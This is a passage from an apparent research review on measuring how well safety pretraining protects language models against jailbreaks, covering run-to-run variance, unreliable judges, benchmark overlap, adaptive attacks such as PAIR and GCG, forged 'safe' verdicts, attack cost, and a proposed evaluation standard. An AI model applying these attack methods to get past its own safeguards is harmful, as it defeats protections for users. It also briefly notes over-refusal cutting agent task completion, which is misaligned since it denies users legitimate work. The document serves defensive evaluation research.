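A reliable jailbreak here is a prompt that works at least nine times in ten. The last column compares attack templates, which wrap different requests in the same text. For pairs where one template beats the other by 10 to 20 points on the first model, it shows how often the order reverses on the second.

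Which prompts break a model therefore depends much more on the pretraining run than on the data. This held for all 25 recipes, and also at 150 million and 300 million parameters for the one recipe tested at other sizes. Reusing the random seed makes runs only slightly more alike. The team pretrained one model twice more with the same starting weights and data order, but tiny differences in GPU arithmetic made such runs diverge from the first step onward. The resulting models correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for ordinary separate runs on that data.

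Still, 0.811 is a high correlation, and most prompts that work on a model from one training run also work on a model from another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different run on the same data. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often on the second model.

Even this small loss can bias a test of safety pretraining. If a researcher collects prompts that work on an undefended model and sends them to a model pretrained on safer data, the second model will tend to comply slightly less often because it comes from another run. This makes the safety data look more effective than it is. Tests of defenses added in post-training largely avoid this problem because both models can share a base model, and the loss between two such models was under 1%.

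### How often a model breaks

Chang and colleagues also report a result more favorable to data-centric methods. They averaged each model's rate over all the jailbreak prompts and divided the variance between models into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%), and the order of the post-training examples for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide, but together the results suggest that changing the data has little effect on which jailbreaks work and may substantially affect how many do.

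These recipes are ordinary corpora built from web collections such as C4 and FineWeb, and were not designed as safety interventions. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of what rewriting harmful text or adding refusals could achieve. It also depends on how much the recipes differ. If some had included a lot of refusal data, the recipe's share might have been much larger.

The study is more directly useful for measuring noise. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order differed from that given by the averages of all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time. A single model's ASR estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Testing three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points.

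The difference between two single models has a larger standard error, √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9.5 points. By this rough guide, the fall in SafeLM's ASR from 38.8% to 23.0% with ordinary decoding is too large to dismiss as chance. The contributions of its separate ingredients are much less certain. Chance could explain both the 8.5-point drop after adding refusal dialogues and the drop of 2 to 5 points after adding moral education texts. The drop after adding rewritten documents was 10.2 points, only slightly more than 9.5.

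The surprising finding that training on only the safest documents raised ASR also looks weaker, because the 5.0-point increase was about one standard error. O'Brien and colleagues used models from the SafeLM project, so their result for few-shot prompts may reflect the same pretraining runs.

This yardstick is approximate. Chang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts and a judge that greatly overcounted successes, which may exaggerate the noise in percentage points. But Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on school mathematics before the final test, which adds random variation. The two setups are otherwise fairly similar, since both used small models and drew on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak for safety training.

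The later attacks on SafeLM have the same limitation. Shang and colleagues and *Beyond Safe Data* both tested the released model without retraining it. Their results show how that model behaves but are weaker evidence of the effect its data would have in another run. Compute is the obvious obstacle to repeating the training. Each of Chang and colleagues' new pretraining runs took about 745 GPU-hours, while safety training for a finished base model took about 30.

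### Empty jailbreaks

Every figure above also depends on a judge. Souly and colleagues began to doubt judges after trying to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They call these empty jailbreaks, and counting them as successes makes a model look less robust than it is.

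"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared nine automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a search for refusal phrases rated responses 0.48 higher than the human raters did. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's scoring instructions were each only about 0.01 too high.

Empty answers are common partly because jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would have answered the requests without them, so any change in its answers had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its abilities. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

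Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that two automated judges can disagree widely. They tested three open models on 50 AdvBench requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A keyword search gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

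Repeated sampling makes a judge's false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent each unmodified request 100 times to Llama 2 and found an attack success rate of 100% with keyword matching and 50% with the stricter judge. Adaptive attacks that keep the best of many attempts have the same problem.

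### False alarms and missed successes

Judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people confirm, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The HarmBench classifier, which Maini and colleagues used for SafeLM, had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three small general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, which means the weakest missed 94% of successful attacks.

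If f is the share of unsuccessful attacks that a judge wrongly counts as successes, then

measured ASR = recall × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR).

When recall and f are the same for the undefended and defended models, subtracting one ASR from the other gives

measured drop = (recall − f) × true drop.

Gao's results imply an f of about 0.16 for the HarmBench classifier, so the classifier would measure a true drop of 30 points as about 24. Equal errors on both models therefore make a safety method look less effective than it is.

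But the errors are often unequal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a small comparison in which the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Chao and colleagues found only 78.3% agreement for the same classifier on another set of responses, with many false alarms on harmless requests. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In SafeLM's own results, the classifier gave ASRs of 0.0% to 1.6% after safety training, which suggests that false alarms are rare on plain refusals. False alarms are more likely after fine-tuning or under attack, when a model may ramble or partly comply.

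Safety pretraining could also change the style of a model's answers so that a judge labels harmful ones as safe, which would look like a safety gain. A model trained on refusals and cautionary rewrites might apologize or add an educational introduction and then provide the harmful content anyway. Gao tested how such additions affect judges by placing harmless text around harmful responses. A single refusal sentence at the start changed the verdict of the three general-purpose judges in 39% to 88% of cases, and an educational introduction did so in 31% to 81%. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in fewer than 2% of cases for either addition, so it is a good choice for evaluating SafeLM in this respect.

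### Judging very small models

Automated judges are especially error-prone on weak models because a willing answer may still be incoherent or wrong. Chang and colleagues checked their judge, WildGuard, by labeling 400 responses from their one-billion-parameter models by hand. WildGuard flagged 98% of the responses that annotators considered compliant, but annotators agreed with only 53% of its compliant labels. Correcting for this reduced the average ASR on jailbreak prompts from 52.8% to 27.8%. Judge error does not seem to explain the main finding about pretraining runs, because human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern, though with a wide interval.

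*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) included another model of this size, Gemma-3-1B, in a larger study with 6,642 human labels. It reports that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. This average overstates the problem for a whole benchmark, because the annotators labeled only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the obvious, easy-to-judge refusals. The result does show how unreliable judges are on disputed cases, which often decide whether an attack counts as successful.

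Schwinn and colleagues asked annotators to rate compliance even if the information was false, and Chang and colleagues' guidelines counted an attempt as harmful even if it was of little use, so neither set of labels shows whether a small model's answer would help anyone. A judge that counts compliance alone may make a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters look more dangerous than it is. A judge that requires useful content may instead make the safety data look effective when the model failed because of its limited ability. A larger model that complied just as often would then have a higher ASR.

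SafeLM's limited ability probably affects its absolute ASR more than the difference in ASR between training recipes. The models compared were about equally capable, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the drop from 38.8% to 23.0%. It is unknown how large the drop would be in a much more capable model.

### Overlap between safety data and tests

The instructions for generating SafeLM's refusal dialogues list eight kinds of harm: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, and privacy. The first six match the first six of JailbreakBench's ten categories, in the same order and almost the same words. Maini and colleagues also say they drew on JailbreakBench's categories when they classified harmful text in their training data.

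This overlap is different from training on the test, because the dialogues came from harmful web pages rather than benchmark requests, and a developer has good reason to cover the harms that people worry about most. But it affects only the safety-pretrained model, so the gain on these benchmarks could be larger than the gain on other kinds of harm. JailbreakBench has at least two categories that the instructions do not name, and a simple check would be to compare SafeLM's ASR on those with its ASR on the rest.

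The four benchmarks used for SafeLM also overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and the trigger-detection competition that supplied the fourth benchmark's requests. Good results on all four are therefore weaker evidence than good results on four independent tests would be.

Exact copies are a more serious concern in post-training data, which often includes jailbreaks collected from the web. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training method, describes removing 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix because those prompts shared long runs of words with its own safety tests. Maini and colleagues used both datasets but do not mention a similar check in their account of post-training.

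Chang and colleagues used the same kind of search to remove test prompts that resembled their post-training data. They dropped 240 of about 6,500, and all but 16 of those were jailbreak templates written by people. This suggests copying is much less common among plain requests like those used to test SafeLM. But their training data came from the Tulu 3 project, which had already removed some overlaps, and their test set did not include AdvBench or JailbreakBench as such.

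Test prompts worded like the training data can raise a detector's score even when none are exact copies. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes harmful-prompt detectors trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 2 to 3 points on the 412 test prompts least like the training data. Unfamiliar wording may explain only part of that drop, because these prompts also used attack strategies missing from the training data.

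Overlap in SafeLM's post-training data is unlikely to have caused the reported gain, because the standard model received nearly the same examples. The overlap may have made the benefit look smaller by helping both models refuse familiar requests, leaving little difference between them before the mathematics fine-tuning.

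## What standard a pretraining-based safety claim should meet

Several teams have concluded that published jailbreak figures are unreliable, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want larger and better fixed benchmarks, while others trust only attacks that an expert has designed for the specific defense. A compromise is one strong automated attack that everyone runs. The choice is harder for safety pretraining than for most defenses, because a team that has just paid for pretraining may have little money left for attacks.

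### What fixed benchmarks do well

A fixed list of prompts takes little compute to run, and other teams can repeat the test on their own models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticize such lists as too small and repetitive, but they also give reasons to use them. Strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so a short list may be all that a university group has the compute to test, and 50 requests can reveal a large effect. They add that other fields have advanced with flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved quickly even though researchers criticized the usual metrics for disagreeing with human judgment.

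The comparison with image generators is not very reassuring for security, because attackers look for the prompts that a benchmark missed, while nobody searches for an image generator's worst picture.

Fixed prompts are most useful for detecting when a model gets worse from one version to the next. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on HarmBench requests. An attacker with eight fixed templates and ten attempts per request succeeded on 50% of requests after instruction tuning, 67% after training on preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This simple test was enough to show that later training had weakened the model's refusals.

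Fixed prompts can also be highly effective. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks on five models. One set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests. PAIR, which revises its prompts after reading the model's replies, averaged 60.8% with up to 100 attempts. A fixed list can therefore give convincing evidence that a model is vulnerable, although it can't show that a model is robust.

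### How benchmarks go out of date

A benchmark contains only the attacks that existed when its developers froze it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with AI agents that turn jailbreak papers into working code in about 28 minutes per attack. They rebuilt 30 attacks this way, and the average attack success rate was only 0.26 percentage points above the published average, though individual rates were on average 5.7 points above or below their published figures.

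Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge. The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, with a mean of 29.5%. A benchmark with only the weaker attacks would have made this model look almost perfectly safe. Their system keeps the list of attacks current, but the attacks aren't aimed at any particular defense, and the team has left defenses and gradient-based attacks for future work.

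Results from different standardized tests can also conflict. Fang and colleagues found that attacks which wrap the request in code or another formal structure succeeded only 2.1% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. In *Fair ASR*, a set of templates that use code succeeded on 83.5% of requests to the same model. Both figures may be correct, since the attacks, requests and judges differ. But two developers who each ran only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions if they chose different ones.

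### Attacks designed for one defense

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses and concluded that no single attack strategy would have worked on all of them. The same is true of language models. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both the open model Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety.

| Attack, up to ten steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
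|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The safety training helped against PAIR but made the model much easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the training covered fluent attacks but not the odd strings that GCG produces. Beyer and colleagues describe the reverse case. R2D2, a model trained against GCG, resisted similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR. In both cases, a developer could have chosen a well-known attack that made the defense look good.

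The drawback of hand-designed attacks is that their success depends on who designs them. A failed attack may only show that the attacker lacked skill or time, and defenses that faced different attacks are hard to compare. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that these difficulties are getting worse. Their team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who helped break many of the image defenses. The team says that language-model security lacks a formal definition of harm, a limit on what the attacker may type and a reliable way to search for the worst case. Tamper resistance is even harder to test, because the attacker searches over the model's weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

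Rando and colleagues advise separating two kinds of research. A paper about a real security risk can show that an attack works even if nobody can define harm precisely. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a small, well-defined problem where researchers can measure progress. MedSafetyWorld, which uses invented drugs, is a good example because its developers can check every answer exactly. Rando and colleagues also give the opposing view, that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones.

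Their pessimism applies most strongly to claims that a model is safe in absolute terms. Claims about safety pretraining usually compare two models, which makes them easier to test. The attack still has to be strong, but the researcher can check that it works on the undefended model and then run it under the same conditions on the defended one.

### An automated attack that adapts

AutoAttack gave image researchers a common test that computes new attacks for each model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that neglecting such rigorous, standardized testing led to many image defenses that later failed, and warn that language-model research may repeat the pattern.

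Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, propose an equivalent for jailbreaks. They distinguish adaptive attacks, which a person designs for one defense, from "adapting" attacks, which adjust automatically to the target's replies. In their method, an attacker language model writes prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that drew high-scoring replies. The attacker needs only the target's replies, so it also works on systems with hidden filters.

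Every attack in the main comparison could sample 512 replies per request. Against Circuit Breakers, the new automated attack succeeded on 62% of the requests it had trained on and 72% of unseen requests. GCG succeeded on none of them. Nasr and colleagues had reached 100% against Circuit Breakers with different requests and a different judge. The automated attack may therefore understate the weakness, but it would still have shown a developer that the defense had failed, whereas GCG alone would have given the defense a perfect score.

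This attack has two limits as a common standard. First, it optimizes for a judge's score, so it also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. One of the researchers labeled replies without knowing which attack or defense had produced them, and found that automated judges overstated ASR by up to 213%. After correction for these errors, the attack still did considerably better than the strongest alternative. Second, it only writes prompts, so it can't forge a "safe" verdict inside the reply of a model trained with safety reflections. A standard attack is a good minimum, but evaluators still have to ask how each defense works and what would defeat it.

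### Counting what an attack costs

An ASR without a stated budget is hard to interpret, because a more persistent attacker almost always does better. *Fair ASR* compared attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. With five attempts per request, TAP, in which a language model explores several lines of revision, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 attempts, Best-of-N did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for TAP. The ranking of defenses can also change with the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that under the PAIR attack, Qwen3-4B was safer than its SafeRL version at low budgets but less safe at higher ones.

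The two teams disagree about how to measure the effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so a researcher can add up those used by the target model, the attacking model and any gradient calculations. He, Wen and colleagues prefer to count calls to the target model. Outsiders can't see how much computation a commercial model uses, and providers limit or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious requests. Limbach and colleagues lost their OpenAI account this way during early experiments, despite having a research grant for red-teaming.

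Counting operations can also make a larger model look more robust than it is, because each query takes more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against a 7-billion-parameter model as against a 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query also takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the apparent resistance may therefore come from the extra computation needed to run a larger model. This doesn't affect comparisons between models of the same size.

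The best unit depends on what the attacker is short of. For a model behind an API, that is usually calls. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many calls as their hardware allows, so computation matters more. For a filtered model, it may be the amount of suitable text that the attacker has to find. *TRACE* (2026) offers a summary that works with any unit:

cost per success = average cost per request / ASR.

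Dividing the defended model's average attempts per successful attack by the undefended model's shows how much more effort an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker averages 20 attempts per request on the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests, which comes to 25 attempts per success. If the attacker averages 60 attempts on the defended model and succeeds on 60%, that comes to 100 attempts per success, or four times as many. The ratio is useful, but it should be reported with the attack success rate (ASR), because this attacker still succeeds on most requests.

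### Ten requirements

The table pairs each requirement with a failure it would have prevented or exposed. The last column shows whether the requirement comes from published guidance or is an inference, meaning that it follows from the experimental results but is not in the guidance cited in this section.

| Requirement | Failure that motivates it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Reflection pretraining had an ASR of 7.00% after harmful fine-tuning when the provider kept control, and 79.50% when it did not | Published |
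| Aim at least one attack at the defense's own mechanism | A forged "safe" verdict raised one model's ASR from 2.20% to 64.20% | Published |
| Attack an undefended control with the same post-training and budget | Meta-SecAlign's advantage fell from 30 points to 4 under a stronger attack | Published for budgets, inferred for post-training |
| Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds | Pooling three attackers revealed up to 2.4 times as many successes as the best one | Published |
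| Plot success against the attacker's cost | Unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time with one response each and 83% with fifty | Published |
| Plant a weakness that the attack must find | One image attack found only 4% of the planted examples | Published for images, inferred for language models |
| Repeat the pretraining run | Single models put two data recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time | Inferred |
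| Check the judge by hand | Annotators agreed with only 53% of one judge's reports of compliance | Published |
| Test usefulness and over-refusal | PIGuard cut the tasks an agent completed from 57% to 31% | Published |
| Release the checkpoints, including the control | Outside teams found SafeLM's weakness to prefilling only because its weights were public | Partly published |

Several of the published requirements come from Beyer and colleagues, who ask that every safety result include matched attack budgets, more than one judge, hand-checked responses and an over-refusal test. Rando and colleagues complain that undisclosed changes to commercial models make results impossible to reproduce. The requirement that developers also release the control model is an inference from that complaint.

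The control needs the most care. Small differences in code can change an attack's result, so the researcher should run the same implementation on both models. Beyer and colleagues tried several reasonable versions of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got attack success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%. If an attack targets the defense's own mechanism, it has no direct equivalent for the control, which lacks that mechanism. In that case, it is fair to give the control the best general attack available and spend the same effort tuning that attack.

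Hand-checking should also cover both models. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges' attack success rates could vary by up to 24% from one model to another, even among models built from the same base. Judge error that differs between models can create a false safety gain or hide a real one. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense, but for a comparison between two models, 100 from each would be better.

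Developers often use a language model to label safety pretraining data. If the same model then judges the responses, the defended model may simply have learned that judge's criteria for harm. Rando and colleagues warn about the same circularity in output filters. Maini and colleagues avoided it when measuring SafeLM's attack success rate by labeling the data with one set of models and using HarmBench's classifier to judge compliance.

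Researchers should measure usefulness with the same decoding method they use to measure safety. When Sam and colleagues did this for SafeBeam, they had to add a category to their over-refusal test to cover replies that stopped when the model produced the harmfulness tag. A provider could replace such a reply with a standard safe message, but a user with a harmless question would still get no answer.

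### Planting a weakness in a language model

The binarization test plants an adversarial example by replacing an image classifier's last layer, and it has no direct equivalent for language models. The following version for language models is inferred from the image test and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

1. Copy the defended model and choose a harmless subject to stand in for harmful requests. Train the copy to refuse questions about that subject, except when the prompt has certain planted features, in which case it replies with a code word.
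2. Confirm that the planted features work, that the copy still refuses plain questions, and that the defense still operates.
3. Send random prompts, with as many attempts as the attack will have, to make sure that guessing rarely succeeds.
4. Run the original attack with only its target text changed, and count the requests on which it obtains the code word.

A program can search for the code word, so there is no need for a judge. Because the subject is harmless, nobody has to build a model that gives dangerous answers.

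The size of the planted weakness is hard to choose. With 500 attempts per request, a random prompt should trigger it no more than about 0.01% of the time, so that guessing succeeds on fewer than 5% of requests. But if only a single secret string triggered it, the test would be impossible to pass, because the model would behave normally until the attacker typed the whole string, and the search would get no feedback from partial matches. The copy should therefore become gradually less likely to refuse as a prompt includes more of the planted features.

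The extra training could also weaken the defense by accident, as harmless fine-tuning often does, and the attack might then succeed without finding the planted weakness. Running the attack on a second copy, trained the same way but without the planted weakness, would show whether this happened. If the attack does equally well on both copies, the test doesn't measure the attack's strength.

Data filtering needs a different version of this test, because the attacker is trying to teach the model something. Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling some of the weights can slow a model's learning without changing its answers. A researcher could rescale the unfiltered model this way, which normally relearns quickly, and then run the fine-tuning attack. A good attack should still succeed about as fast as before. The plain gradient descent that Rosati and colleagues used would fail this test, because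 it needed almost twice as many updates on the slowed model.

### What a small laboratory can afford

Most of these tests take little compute compared with pretraining. On a single mid-range data-center GPU, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most an hour for PAIR or the templates and 3 to 10 hours for GCG, with 200 requests and ten steps each. Running all three attacks on both a defended model and its control would take at most 24 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model, so the attacks would add roughly 3%, although the two teams' hardware may differ.

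That version of GCG is very short, however. It tests 1,280 candidate suffixes per request, while the usual setup tests 256,000, or 200 times as many. At that rate, a full-length attack on 200 requests would take at least 600 GPU-hours per model, nearly as much as the pretraining run. A small laboratory could cut this to about 150 GPU-hours by attacking only 50 requests, chosen at random before it sees any results. It could also stop the attack early and publish the whole curve of success rate against steps, since Beyer and colleagues found that GCG gets much of its success in far fewer steps than researchers usually allow.

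Repeating the pretraining takes the most compute of any requirement, so the sensible compromise is to train one large model and repeat the comparison at a small size. Pretraining compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both shrink in proportion, a model with 150 million parameters needs about 2% as much compute as one with a billion, or 17 GPU-hours by Chang and colleagues' figure. Three runs on the new data and three on the ordinary data would take about 100 GPU-hours. A small model may not behave like a large one, but six runs would at least show whether the effect is larger than the variation between runs. A laboratory without the compute for even this can compare its result with the gap of up to 9.5 points that chance could produce between single models in Chang and colleagues' study.

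Teams that don't pretrain models can still do useful work, because SafeLM and the Deep Ignorance models are public, and so are versions without the safety data. Designing an attack on SafeBeam or on the harmfulness tags would take expertise and a few GPU-days, and we would learn more about safety pretraining from it than from another new model with a low ASR on static benchmarks.

### Three studies measured against the standard

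The next table applies the requirements to the original SafeLM paper, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP) as *Beyond Safe Data* tested it, and Deep Ignorance. "None described" means only that no such step appears in the study's main account, which is a weaker verdict than "not met".

| Requirement | SafeLM | SRP | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Attack on the mechanism | Not met | Partly met | Met |
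| Matched control and budget | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Worst case per request | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Success against cost | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Planted weakness | Not met | None described | Partly met |
| Several pretraining runs | None described | Partly met | None described |
| Hand-checked judge | None described | None described | Not needed |
| Usefulness and over-refusal | Met | Met | Met |
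| Released checkpoints | Met | None described | Met |

SafeLM does badly on attacks because its developers tested plain requests and harmless fine-tuning, and never optimized a prompt against the model. They specify these tests clearly but don't describe an attacker's knowledge or budget. Their control model had almost the same post-training but no counterpart to SafeBeam. Other teams have since filled some of the gaps by attacking the public checkpoints.

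SRP has the clearest threat model of the three. Its developers assume an attacker who can use the provider's inference and fine-tuning services but can't obtain the weights. The version with reflections only in post-training is an excellent control because it isolates what pretraining adds. The attack on the mechanism earns only partial credit because the team forged verdicts in very small models and not in the main ones. The team also plotted ASR against the amount of harmful fine-tuning, but not against the compute used for GCG. The mark for repeated runs is generous, since the team never describes training the same model twice. However, it did train models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and one lucky run could not explain why SRP had the lowest ASR at every size.

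Deep Ignorance meets the requirement for an attack on the mechanism because O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge, both through the prompt and by fine-tuning. They reported most attacks separately but also tested fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt. Circuit Breakers served as a rough substitute for a planted weakness, since its quick failure showed that the fine-tuning attack could break a safeguard. It didn't show that the attack was the fastest available, which Rosati and colleagues later disputed. Deep Ignorance needs no hand-checked judge for its main result because its test questions have known answers.

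The marks shouldn't be added up, because failing to attack the mechanism is much more serious than failing to release a checkpoint, at least for anyone deciding whether to rely on the defense.

### Wording a claim that rests on static tests

Many developers will have only static results when they first publish. Those results are worth reporting if the wording matches them. The caption of SafeLM's main chart says that safety pretraining yields "Natively Aligned and Robust Models Against Attacks", which is more than the tests can support. A more accurate version would be:

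"After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the standard model complied with 38.8% of direct harmful requests from four public benchmarks. The safety-pretrained model complied with 8.4% when it used SafeBeam and at least 20% when it did not. We did not optimize any prompts against either model, so these figures do not show how either would perform against a determined attacker."

The developer should also report the number of requests, the number of pretraining runs and which judge scored the responses. When nobody has attacked the model, "compliance rate on direct requests" is a better name for the measure than "attack success rate" (ASR). The developer should use words such as "robust" and "tamper-resistant" only after testing against an attacker who knows the defense, and even then should state the claim's limits. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* claims lower ASRs only "within our threat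 model" and says that its method fails when users can fine-tune and run the model as they like.

A filtering claim needs similar limits. It should name the knowledge test, the data and optimizer used in the fine-tuning attack, and the point at which the attack stopped. Other researchers can check the claim that "the model did not recover this knowledge within 10,000 steps of this attack," but no finite test could establish that the model cannot learn it.
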